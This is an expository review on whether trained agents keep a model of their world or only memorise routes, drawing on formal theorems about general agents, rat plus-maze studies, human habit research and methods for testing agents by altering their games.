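Singh and colleagues' results with image-labelling networks partly support both sides. The networks lost a general method that still worked, as Branwen would expect. But a moderate penalty on large weights kept them from losing it, which fits Turner's view that the outcome depends on details of training. The split among Lange and Sprekeler's lever-pulling networks also fits this view, because those networks differed only in their random starting weights.

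Branwen accepted that, outside simple games such as Othello, most agents will not converge fully and will keep traces of their earlier world models. He doubted that developers would ever train a large language model that controls a robot for long enough to make it lose most of its knowledge of the world. Such a model has plenty of capacity, and its earlier training favoured keeping abilities in reserve. He also thought developers could easily prevent forgetting, for example by training the network to reconstruct the full state of the game as well as to earn reward. His prediction that agents will lose much of their world model applies mainly to small, specialised models.

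### Competence at many goals

An agent that has to reach many different goals is less able to do without a model of its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone who can query a sufficiently competent agent of this kind can work out an approximate model of its world from its choices alone. The proof holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

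It assumes that the game has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that its probabilities never change. The agent must see the full state and be able to get from any state to any other, which in a board game means that a new game must follow each finished one. The agent receives a goal and the history of play rather than a fixed reward, and chooses its action without randomising.

A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or at some later time. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its depth is the number of goals in the sequence. Goals can also include alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

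Competence means meeting a regret bound, a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal $g$ up to depth $n$, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent achieves } g)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\max_{\pi}P(\pi\text{ achieves }g).$$

With a failure rate $\delta$ of 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best policy would. If $p$ is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and $\hat p$ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then for any $n$ above 1,

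$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a 50% chance and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate is within 0.105 of the true probability at depth 51 and within 0.033 at depth 501. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy, the estimate is within 0.1 at depth 501. The error is zero when the result of a move is certain, as it is everywhere on the 25-cell grid. The estimate is least reliable for very rare transitions, because the error can be large relative to their true probability, and an imperfect agent may not have learned them at all.

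### Reading a probability from one choice

The recovery procedure gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. Suppose that one cell of a maze is icy, and that moving right from it works 70% of the time. The goal requires the agent to return to this cell and try to move right 20 times. The agent succeeds if its very first action is "up" and at most $k$ of the 20 attempts work, or if its very first action is "down" and more than $k$ work. The first action therefore shows which outcome the agent is aiming for.

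The experimenter repeats the query with larger and larger values of $k$. A perfect agent chooses "down" up to $k=13$ and switches to "up" at $k=14$, where 14 or fewer successes become more likely than 15 or more. The estimate is the switching point minus a half, divided by the number of attempts, which gives 0.675 with 20 attempts and would give 0.6975 with 200. A less competent agent may switch early or late, but only where the two bets are so close that choosing the worse one stays within the regret bound. With $\delta=0.5$ and 20 attempts, it must switch between 13 and 15, so the estimate lies between 0.625 and 0.725. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state recovers the whole map.

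Each attempt adds two parts to the goal, so 20 attempts make a goal of depth 41, and deeper goals give a better estimate because they allow more attempts. Agents that can only pursue goals one step ahead reveal much less. To choose the action most likely to reach a target immediately, an agent only needs to know which action is best, and "right" may be best whether its chance of reaching the target is 20%, 70% or 95%. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can put any limit on a single transition probability from such an agent's choices, even if they are always optimal. This distinction depends on how far ahead the goals reach, so the main theorem still applies to an agent that answers instantly if it does well at deep goals.

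Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on random games with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. The average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least-trained agents at depth 10, and 0.031 for the most-trained at depth 200 or more. Deeper goals barely reduced the error for the least-trained agents, which was still 0.155 at depth 600. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked well on average.

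But these agents planned with learned models of the game. The procedure had no access to those models, so the experiment fairly tests whether the procedure can recover an agent's knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that a model-free agent would acquire such knowledge.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Many agents choose their actions randomly, and many games hide part of their state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always succeed at least half as often as the best policy, even though its choices would carry no information.

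Below that limit, the experimenter looks for the point at which the agent starts to put more probability on the other bet. The guarantee is looser than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For a 50% transition, $\delta=0.1$ and 250 attempts, the bound is about 0.046 instead of 0.033. An agent that randomises can therefore have somewhat less precise knowledge of its world, but it still has to learn how that world works.

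The same guarantee holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when all states look alike to it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals in the proof have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can wander at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. It needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed, but not where it is. Because the goals refer to the true states, the agent may also achieve a goal without being able to tell.

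Cifuentes notes that the theorem might not hold if delay were penalised, and that it does not hold for some games if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. In the Frozen T-Maze, the colour signal disappears after the first cell and every step reduces the agent's reward, so the theorem gives little reason to expect an agent to keep a full model.

The original goals combine a huge number of alternative sequences, but Cifuentes showed that two are enough, which extends the theorem to less capable agents. One alternative is a run of successes at the chosen move, and the other is a run of failures. On the icy cell, three successes in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance, while one failure has a 30% chance. An optimal agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. These two choices alone show that the probability of a successful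 move is between 0.68 and 0.72.

### One goal or many

If asked to occupy a particular corner of the board before winning, the win-button agent would still press the button. It would fail at that goal every time, so neither theorem guarantees anything about its knowledge. Branwen's argument gives no reason to expect an agent rewarded for many goals to lose its map, because that agent needs the map to earn its reward. Branwen also holds that reward is sufficient for learning world models where they are needed. The theorems and his argument are compatible because they describe agents with different tasks.

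Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is compatible with the success of model-free training, because their theorem concerns what an agent has learned, however it was trained. A model-free method can produce a general agent if the agent learns what it needs to know along the way. They distinguish their result from the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people have taken to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. The "model" in that theorem may be a policy that takes the same action in every state, so even the win-button agent would qualify.

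Most game-playing agents lie between these extremes. An agent trained to maximise one score from many starting positions encounters many states but has only one goal, like the endgame table. It usually has no input for other goals, so an experimenter can't run the recovery procedure on it. The theorem also describes an agent only at a single moment. If developers train a general agent further on one goal, its map must remain recoverable as long as it stays competent at the others. If it loses that competence, the theorem no longer guarantees that the map has survived.

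The theorem also covers new goals in an unchanged game, so it applies more directly to a moved goal than to a new wall. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to changes in the game itself requires strictly more knowledge. If two features of a game always change together, an agent can pursue any goal in that game without knowing which causes the other, but it needs that knowledge if someone then alters one of them.

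Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy encodes a model of its world, but they note that their theorem leaves open whether the agent uses that model to plan. Suppose a programmer computes the best action for every history and every goal on the 25-cell grid, up to some fixed length and depth, and stores only the answers. An agent that looks up its moves in this enormous table has no separate map and does no searching. The procedure for recovering a model from a policy would still work on this agent, because the table's answers to so many goals jointly determine where each move leads.

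If a wall then blocks (4,1), the table keeps giving the old answers, because it has no single entry for the blocked move that anyone could correct. Its developers could extract the map, mark the wall and compute a new table, but the agent can't do this itself. Conversely, an agent may hold an accurate map but plan with it so badly that its choices don't reveal the map. Examining its internal activity may then reveal more than querying its policy.

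## What practice does to rats and people

Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether a rat that runs a maze well knows where the food is or only which way to turn. Clark Hull held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, so that reaching a junction comes to trigger a turn. Edward Tolman held that rats learn how the parts of a maze relate to one another, and in 1948 he called this knowledge a cognitive map. Watching a rat run from the same start to the same food every day can't show which theory is right, because both predict the same run.

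Early experiments suggested that rats learn a maze as a series of turns. Around 1900, Willard Small ran rats through a copy of the maze at Hampton Court Palace, and two that went blind during the study did as well as the others. John Watson then deprived rats of sight, smell, hearing or whiskers, and they still ran normally. They apparently remembered the movements of their own bodies. But Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij (2024) point out in *Rodent maze studies* that this maze had one start and one goal, so it mainly tested memory for a path.

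### Releasing the rat from the other side

Tolman's laboratory introduced the plus-maze, which has four arms in a cross, in the 1940s to separate the two explanations. In the version most relevant here, a rat always starts in the south arm and always finds food in the west arm, so it can succeed either by going to the food's location or by turning left. After some days of training, the experimenter releases it from the north arm. A rat that heads for the old location now has to turn right, while one that repeats its left turn ends up in the east arm, where it has never found food. The food's usual location and the objects around the maze stay the same, so this tests out-of-trajectory generalisation.

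A rat choosing at random between two arms has an even chance of going to the old place, so a single choice is weak evidence about any one rat, and only the proportions in a group are informative. The landmarks around the maze also affect what the test can show. In an early version, Blodgett and McCutchan gave their rats one landmark, a reflective disc, and moved it to the other side of the room for the test. Most rats ignored the move and made their usual turn. A rat that followed the disc might only have learned to run towards it, so later experimenters put several objects around the maze and moved the rat instead.

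*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the dispute that followed. Rats generally learned places faster than turns in rooms full of objects, but the reverse was true in bare rooms. Frank Restle concluded in 1957 that rats use whatever relevant cues they have and are not place learners or turn learners by nature. Tolman had already suggested that a map can shrink to a narrow strip, which is good enough for getting from A to B but not for taking shortcuts or starting from a new place. He listed several causes, including too few cues, too much frustration and too many repetitions of the original path.

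### The old place survives the switch

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, tested the effect of repetition and looked for its basis in the brain. They trained rats starting from one arm of the maze, with four trials a day for 14 days, and released them from the opposite arm in tests on Days 8 and 16. Three minutes before each test, they injected either lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences the tissue it reaches, or saline as a control. The injection went into either the hippocampus, which supports memory for places, or the caudate nucleus, which helps link stimuli to responses.

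| Injection before the test | Choice on Day 8, after 28 training trials | Choice on Day 16, after 56 training trials |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Old place | Old turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Old turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Old place | Old place |

With more training, the saline rats switched from going to the learned place to repeating the learned turn. But on Day 16, rats with a silenced caudate nucleus still went to the old place. They can't have learned it during the test, which lasted one trial, so they must have kept it through the second week of training. Packard and McGaugh conclude that the place representation "remains intact". That is a little too strong, since a damaged map might still be good enough to choose correctly between two arms. The result does show that practice had not erased the rats' knowledge of the place. It doesn't show whether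 that knowledge was inactive by Day 16 or still active on every trial but overridden by the learned turn.

The learned turn was probably still weak on Day 8, after 28 trials, and came to guide the rats' choices later because it grew stronger. Silencing the hippocampus on Day 8 left the rats with no preference. If they had already learned the turn well and place memory was only suppressing it, they should have turned left.

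In a 1999 follow-up experiment, described in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard changed when rats switched. After early training sessions, he injected the neurotransmitter glutamate into either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus to strengthen the memory forming there. Rats injected in the hippocampus still went to the old place on Day 16, while those injected in the caudate nucleus were already repeating the turn on Day 8. The number of trials alone therefore doesn't determine when a rat switches.

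An old turn can also survive after an animal learns a new one. Goodman describes an experiment in which researchers used light to suppress activity in part of the prefrontal cortex of animals with a well-practised turn. The animals stopped making the turn and later learned a new one. When the researchers suppressed the same area again, the new turn disappeared and the old one returned.

There are many exceptions to the switch from place to turn. In water mazes, where rats swim to a hidden platform, some studies found no initial preference, and others found that rats began with turns and moved to places after more training. The stress of swimming may partly explain this, since stress also favours turns in dry mazes. Some research found the usual switch only in male rats, with females' choices depending on their oestrogen levels, but other research found that females had no preference at any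 level. Rats that had to solve a working-memory problem throughout training did not switch. According to Wijnen and colleagues, training from only a few starting places may be enough to favour turns, even without many repetitions.

### Whether the rat still wants the food

In psychology, a habit is a response that a situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. The usual test is devaluation. The experimenter makes the reward less attractive, by overfeeding the animal or pairing the reward with illness, and then checks whether the animal still works for it. Releasing a rat from the opposite arm doesn't test for habit in this sense, because the rat may repeat a turn while expecting and wanting the food.

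Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018) combined the two tests in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze*. Their 24 rats took an average of 38 trials to learn to find chocolate pellets. Each rat was then tested twice from the opposite arm, once after an hour of free access to the pellets and once after an hour with its ordinary food. Both arms were empty during the tests, so the rats could not learn from eating there that they no longer wanted the pellets.

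After eating ordinary food, 14 rats went to the old place and 10 repeated the turn, so they showed no clear preference. After eating the chocolate pellets, 6 went to the old place and 18 repeated the turn. Kosaki and colleagues infer that place knowledge guides a rat only while it wants what is there, whereas the turn doesn't depend on the value of the food. They consider it unlikely that all the rats knew the place and avoided it once they were full of chocolate, because such rats should have preferred the place just as strongly when they still wanted the pellets. Under either explanation, the rats' knowledge of the place was connected to the current value of the food. In a second experiment, rats with a damaged hippocampus mostly repeated the turn whether or not they had eaten the pellets first.

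Goodman also reviews an experiment with mice that had a different result. After long training, the mice kept running for food that the experimenters had paired with nausea, as expected if running had become a habit. But when they started from the opposite arm, they repeated the old turn less often than mice whose food was still attractive, whereas Kosaki's rats repeated it more often. The unfamiliar start may have made the mice consider the food's value again. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum, a region involved in pursuing goals and switching strategies, removed this difference between the groups of mice.

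These results are hard to reconcile partly because place and turn describe the information an animal uses, while devaluation tests whether it considers the consequences of its actions. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* treats these distinctions separately. It proposes that practice mainly moves behaviour from model-based to model-free control, and that this usually but not always coincides with a move from places to turns. It leaves open why the two shifts so often occur together.

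*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulation that two systems learning side by side are enough to produce most of these results. One component represents the hippocampus and learns a successor representation, the table of expected future visits. The other represents the dorsolateral striatum, the part of the striatum that links stimuli to responses, and learns the value of actions directly from landmarks. The simulated animal relies more on whichever component has been predicting well, with a bias towards the one that needs less computation. With training, it switched from going to a place to repeating a turn. It also reproduced the effects of silencing the caudate nucleus and of feeding rats the pellets beforehand. Coexisting systems could therefore explain the behaviour, although the brain might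 produce it through a different mechanism.

Geerts and colleagues also simulated a case in which relying on the map works less well. In an earlier experiment by Pearce and colleagues, rats swam to a hidden platform that was always at the same distance and direction from a landmark. The experimenters moved both together at the start of each session. Rats with a damaged hippocampus found the platform faster on the first trial than healthy rats, which lingered where it had been. But by the fourth trial, the healthy rats had improved much more.

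### Rats, people and algorithms in a changing maze

Unlike a plus-maze with a fixed start, the Tartarus maze has a layout that keeps changing. It is a square floor of 100 removable sections with an unmarked goal. Nine rats first learned to reach the goal across the whole floor, for chocolate milk. They then had to reach it from ten starting places in each of 25 layouts, where missing sections blocked the direct route. Eighteen people did the same in virtual reality for money, with fog hiding everything except the adjacent sections.

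The researchers compared the routes with those of three algorithms: model-free Q-learning, a successor representation, and a planner that searched a map for the shortest path. The successor representation best matched the choices in 60% of the rats' trials and 70% of the people's. Q-learning was the worst match overall, and people's routes also shared some features with the planner's.

The successor representation, however, was only the closest match among the three algorithms. Rats and people moved more like each other than like any of the algorithms, and both reached the goal more often than the simulated agents. The experiment also didn't compare short with long practice on one layout, so it is evidence about how animals deal with change, and only indirectly about what repetition does to them.

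### From working it out to remembering it

In *Human Performance* (1967), Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided skill learning into three stages. In the cognitive stage, the learner works out what to do, often in words, and makes many mistakes. A new driver, for example, may recite the steps for changing gear. In the associative stage, the learner removes errors and connects particular situations to particular actions. In the autonomous stage, performance is fast and needs little attention, and the learner may struggle to explain it. The stages describe outward behaviour and do not specify what happens to the knowledge the learner started with.

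Gordon Logan proposed a mechanism in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988). In his theory, a person begins with a general method, such as counting to add two numbers. Every time the person solves a problem, memory stores that occasion as a separate trace. The next time the problem comes up, the general method and all the stored traces start together, and whichever produces an answer first determines the response. More traces make it more likely that one of them is fast. The average response time after $N$ encounters should therefore fall along a curve of the form

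$$T=a+bN^{-c},$$

where $a$ is the shortest time possible and $b$ and $c$ describe how much there is to gain from practice and how quickly the gain comes.

A simplified race shows how memory can almost completely replace counting. Suppose counting always takes two seconds, while the time to retrieve each trace follows an exponential distribution with a mean of eight seconds. Counting wins if none of the $N$ traces is retrieved within two seconds, which has a probability of $e^{-N/4}$. Counting wins 78% of the time with one trace, 8% with ten, and less than 1% with 20, although counting itself works as well as before. Logan thought that people may eventually stop using the general method for problems they know.

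Logan tested the theory partly with alphabet arithmetic, in which people check equations such as A + 2 = C. Beginners count through the letters, so they take longer when the number is larger. After many sessions with the same equations, adding five takes hardly longer than adding two. In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic* (1991), Logan and Stuart Klapp gave new letters to people who had practised, and the extra time for larger numbers came back. The skill was specific to the practised equations, like a policy with one action per visited cell. But people could still solve the new equations by counting, so they had not lost the general method.

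### When a familiar answer hides a better one

People don't always return to a general method when it would help. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 units once and 3 units twice. Several more problems could be solved the same way. Luchins then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still worked, but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 was simpler. Most people who had practised used the long method, while nearly everyone who hadn't found the short one.

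Luchins also included a problem that the long method couldn't solve, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. Many practised people failed it, although it takes a single subtraction (28 − 3). When Luchins had some of them write "Don't be blind" on their papers, more of them noticed the short solutions. After practice on only a handful of problems, many people didn't use a general ability they still had.

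Chess players have the same difficulty as people solving the jar problems. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players a position with a well-known checkmating sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who found the familiar mate said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares it involved. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar mate no longer worked, such players could find the shorter one.

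A companion paper, *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), estimated that a familiar solution reduced experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker, but the strongest players were the least affected. More practice doesn't simply make people more rigid, perhaps because the best players have also practised looking for alternatives to their first idea.

Changing the rules of a game can hurt experts more than beginners, depending on what changes. In *Expertise and Intelligent Thinking* (1989), Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had people play bridge against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were superficial, such as renaming the suits. A structural change gave the lead in each trick (one round of cards) to whoever had played the lowest card in the previous trick, instead of to its winner. This hurt experts more than novices, at least at first, because experts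 plan several tricks ahead on the assumption that the winner leads. Renaming the suits left those plans largely intact. The experts could still have been thinking ahead when they struggled, since a plan based on the old rule would also have failed.

### Habits that appear only under pressure

None of these experiments with jars, chess or bridge tested whether people had formed habits in the strict sense, because the participants still wanted to solve the problem or win. Attempts to produce strict habits in people through long training have had mixed results. Sanne de Wit, Merel Kindt and colleagues reported five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). In several tasks, they gave healthy volunteers shorter or longer training and then made some outcomes worthless. Longer training did not make people more likely to keep responding for outcomes they no longer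 wanted. The training may have been too short, or a laboratory task may encourage people to think about what they are doing.

Robert Hardwick, Alexander Forrence and colleagues found another possible reason in *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation* (2019). They trained people to press a key for each of several symbols, then swapped the correct keys for some of the symbols. People who had practised for days could press the new keys if they had enough time, but often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. People with little practice rarely made this mistake. The old response was ready early, and a slower, deliberate one replaced it if there was time, so a test without time pressure would not have revealed the habit.

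This means that a flexible response can hide a habit, just as the rats' practised turn hid their knowledge of the place. It doesn't show that de Wit's volunteers had hidden habits, because the tasks were different and Hardwick and colleagues changed the correct response, not the value of an outcome. Correlations from everyday life are harder to interpret. Goodman and Packard (2016), in *Memory Systems and the Addicted Brain*, cite a study in which regular players of action video games were more likely than others to use habit memory in a virtual maze. The games may have encouraged this, or people who already navigate that way may enjoy them more.

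### How far the comparison with networks holds

The plus-maze test carries over well to artificial agents, since an experimenter can also start an agent somewhere new. Like agents with memorised routes, Logan's practised adders are quick only on what they have practised. Limited variety favours a narrow procedure in rats and people as well as in agents, although the reasons differ. In the plus-maze, the experimenter fixes the positions of the start and the food, so from the first trial a left turn works as well as knowing the place. In policy confounding, the agent's own behaviour makes the narrow rule work.

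The most important difference between rats and networks is how they store the two kinds of knowledge. A rat's place memory and its practised turn depend on different brain regions, so Packard and McGaugh could silence one region and see the other guide behaviour. A typical network policy has a single set of weights, so practice on the usual route can overwrite a map, much as training gave one layer of Singh and colleagues' image-labelling networks a new function. The survival of place memory in rats is no reason to expect a map to survive in such a network. The rat findings are a better guide to agents with separate components, such as the foraging agent of Madani and colleagues.

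People and mice can also change how they choose in unusual situations. Hardwick's participants overcame the old response when they had time to think, and the mice seemed to reconsider when they started from an unfamiliar arm. A policy network without search does the same amount of computation for every move, so extra time has no effect. Such an agent also usually has no equivalent of an appetite that an experimenter could satisfy before a test. It can't detect that the reward has lost its value unless its input includes the current goal or the reward's value.

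Rats and artificial agents also get very different amounts of practice. Packard and McGaugh's rats had 56 training trials, and after 28 they still preferred the old place. An artificial agent may play millions of games after it has settled on a route. If training keeps adjusting the part of the agent that stores the map, two weeks of training in rats gives little indication of how much of the map will remain.

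## Testing an agent by changing its game

Experimenters found out what rats had learned by releasing them from the other side of a plus-maze, and the same approach works on agents. Agents are easier to test in some ways, because the experimenter can switch off their learning, so that one test doesn't affect the next, and can start a thousand games from the same state.

### The order of work

1. Record the usual paths. With learning off, run a few hundred unaltered games and log every state the agent visits and every action it takes.
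2. Choose one change. It should affect the recorded paths or put the agent somewhere off them, while leaving the game about as hard and the screen about the same.
3. Write down what an agent with a map and an agent with a memorised route would each do, move by move.
4. Run the controls. These are random play in both versions, an agent trained on the altered version, and a sham change that alters the screen but not the route.
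5. Score the agent's first games after the change. Measure separately how fast it recovers when learning is on.

The recording matters because a state that looks odd to the experimenter may be routine for the agent. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends that researchers think critically about whether their supposedly off-path states differ from those the agent reaches on its own. Such states often differ from the usual ones in several ways at once, so a failure there doesn't show which difference caused it. Changing a single parameter of the game makes the cause easier to find.

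Writing down predictions before testing rules out useless tests. In the 25-cell grid, four moves right and four moves up lead to the top right corner from every cell, so changing the starting cell can't expose an agent that replays this list of moves. The predictions for the per-cell policy are more useful.

| Change in the grid | Policy with one action per visited cell | Map with search | What remains open |
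|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (2,4), off the usual path | Has no entry for this cell, so its move is arbitrary | Arrives in four moves | An agent that succeeds may simply have practised from many cells |
| Wall on (4,1) | Stays at (3,1) | Arrives in eight moves | An agent that fails may have had a map and lost it, or have one it doesn't use |
| Goal moved to (1,5) and shown on screen | Walks to (5,5) | Arrives in four moves | An agent that fails may have a map but no way to take in a new goal |
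| Red tile beside the goal removed | Walks its usual route | Walks a shortest route | Both succeed, so only an agent that follows the tile stands out |

### From scores to a result

An invented example shows the arithmetic. An agent averages 0.95 in the original game and 0.32 in the altered one, and random play averages 0.05 in both. The share of the agent's advantage over random play that remains is

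$$\frac{0.32-0.05}{0.95-0.05}=0.30.$$

A second agent, trained on the altered game, averages 0.95 on it, so the game is still solvable and the first agent's drop in score is due to the agent rather than the game. If the second agent had reached only 0.50 after thorough training, the first would have kept 0.27 out of an attainable 0.45, or 60%.

If these scores are the proportion of games won and the altered test ran for 100 games, the true score could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.41 because of chance alone. The remaining share would then be between 0.20 and 0.40. This range applies to only one trained agent. Lange and Sprekeler's lever-pulling networks behaved in opposite ways after identical training from different starting weights, so it is worth testing several agents.

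Tests should measure an agent's performance on first exposure to a changed game separately from its relearning. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) defines four measures. Resilience compares the agent's best performance before the change with its performance afterwards, without any adaptation. One-shot adaptive performance is its performance after a single game in the altered version. Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps until performance levels off again, and asymptotic adaptive performance is the level it reaches.

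Resilience gives the best indication of what the agent already knew. Fast relearning is weaker evidence of a map, because better exploration or a better way of processing the screen also speeds it up. Measures of relearning speed can also make a method look better than it is. Balloch's comparison of exploration methods calculated adaptive efficiency only from runs that levelled off in both versions of the game, which leaves out the worst failures. Anyone using this measure should report how many runs failed.

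A hidden change complicates the first game because no agent can plan around an invisible wall before bumping into it. If the agent stores its map in its weights, switching learning off stops it from correcting the map after the bump. The fairest test is therefore to let the agent learn from the bump alone and see what it does next.

### Pushing the agent off its path

Slightly disturbing the timing of actions is enough to expose an agent that replays a memorised list of them. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) applied such a disturbance to a widely used collection of Atari 2600 games in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The original console had no source of randomness, so each game began in the same state and the same actions always had the same result. An agent could score well by memorising a good sequence and ignoring the screen.

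To measure how well, they used a program called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has met as a branch of a tree. It follows the best branch found so far and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. Because nothing in the game is random, one visit shows what a branch is worth. According to Machado and colleagues, an earlier comparison that used a different scoring protocol found that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

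Their remedy was sticky actions. At every frame, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A new action therefore takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time, and later still 6% of the time. The agent can choose a different action while it waits, which it couldn't do under a fixed delay. The researchers ran the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames in each version of five games and averaged the scores of the last 100 games.

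| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's high scores in Asterix and Space Invaders depended on exact repetition. DQN's scores were steady under sticky actions, but those agents had also trained with sticky actions, so the scores show only that DQN can learn to cope with the disturbance. A DQN agent trained without sticky actions might still have memorised its timing. To find out, a developer would have to switch sticky actions on only for the test.

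Sticky actions also fail to disrupt some memorised routes. In the 25-cell grid, the only turn on the usual route is at (5,1), where a repeated "right" bumps the agent into the edge. An agent following the action list loses a move there in a quarter of games and stops short of the goal. An agent using the per-cell policy chooses "up" again and always reaches the goal without leaving its path. On a staircase-shaped route, the same repeats would have taken the per-cell agent into cells it had never visited.

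Other disturbances have their own drawbacks. Making the agent wait for a random number of frames before it starts, as some researchers do, defeats the simplest memorised lists of actions. But it has no effect in Freeway, and methods like the Brute still do well because everything after the start is predictable. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is harsher. In Q\*bert, one wrong jump can make the character fall off a pyramid and lose a life, so a low score may reflect the random actions more than the agent's ability.

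Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, moved agents much further from their usual paths. One agent, the "stranger", controlled a simulated walking robot first, and then the agent under test took over. It passed if it kept going for a set number of steps without a catastrophic failure such as a fall. Lan and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods for each of four robots, 160 in all. Each agent took a turn as the stranger, and the researchers picked five takeover states from each of the best 100 of its 200 runs.

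On the humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO failed from 3.9% of the states they had reached themselves, but from 81.6% of those reached by other PPO agents. For SAC, a method that rewards varied actions, the figures were 0.9% and 38.0%. The low failure rates on the agents' own states are the solvability control, because they show that a competent agent could nearly always continue from those states. On a four-legged robot, PPO agents failed from only 3.5% of other PPO agents' states, probably because four legs make a fall less likely.

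Recordings of the SAC agents suggested a possible reason for the failures. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a fixed posture that differed between agents, so an agent that took over had to correct the posture before it could run as usual. Even agents trained with the same method had almost no states in common. Lan and colleagues suspect that the agents had memorised actions for a limited set of states without learning to balance in general. However, results varied widely between pairings, with SAC's average of 38.0% having a standard deviation of 33.9 points.

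A low value for an agent's own estimate of future reward may also warn of failure. When SAC agents took over the humanoid from other SAC agents, this estimate averaged 103 in states from which they went on to fail and 305 in states from which they succeeded, compared with 590 in their own states. The ranges overlap too much to predict every fall, but a developer could log the estimate during use to see when an agent is far from familiar states.

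### Blocking a path or opening a shorter one

A wall across the usual path gives every agent a reason to change course, but an agent that keeps to its old route may never come across a new opening.

In Balloch's lava maze experiments, which agent adapted better depended on how the game changed. At first, lava was deadly and agents learned to go round it. It then became harmless, which opened a shorter path, but nothing on the screen showed the change. DreamerV2, which learns a model of its game and practises inside it, did not find the shorter path in any of three runs. PPO, which learns no model, did adapt. In the reverse experiment, safe lava became harmful. DreamerV2 recovered fully and faster than PPO, which never regained its best performance.

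An agent that avoids lava has no reason to check whether it is still deadly, so DreamerV2's failure to find the shortcut is weak evidence against its having a map. A fairer test would place the agent on the harmless lava, let it learn from the experience, and then return it to the start.

An agent can get round a blocked path without having a map, for example by turning left whenever it bumps into something. Russek and colleagues' barrier test is stricter, because the agent learns about the barrier from the cell beside it and then goes back to the start. An agent with a working map takes the detour at once, while one that only reacts to the barrier walks up to it again. The maze must have a dead end long enough that turning early saves moves.

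### Moving or devaluing the reward

Feeding rats before a devaluation test changes how much they want the food without giving them any new practice in the maze. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar test for learning agents, called local change adaptation (LoCA). It changes the reward in one place and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes everywhere else.

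The game can end in two places on opposite sides, T1 and T2. The reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2, so T1 is the better choice from most states. A one-way passage near T1 keeps an agent from leaving once it has entered. The experiment has three phases.

- In Phase 1, the agent trains over the whole game until its behaviour settles.
- In Phase 2, T1 pays only 1, and the agent starts every game beyond the one-way passage. All it can learn is that T1 has become less valuable.
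- In Phase 3, the agent can again start far from T1. If it has a good map and plans well, it should head for T2 in its first game, although it last saw T2 in Phase 1.

The researchers paused training regularly in Phase 3 and measured the fraction $f_i$ of test games in which the agent reached T2 in time. With $\Delta$ training steps between tests, the LoCA regret is

$$\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta.$$

Regret is zero for an agent that goes to T2 from the start. In a grid of 25 by 4 cells, an agent that learned a model and planned with value iteration had a regret of zero. Its regret stayed at zero when the researchers made its model learn ten times more slowly, because Phase 1 was long enough for the model to catch up. Q-learning had a regret of about 39,500 steps.

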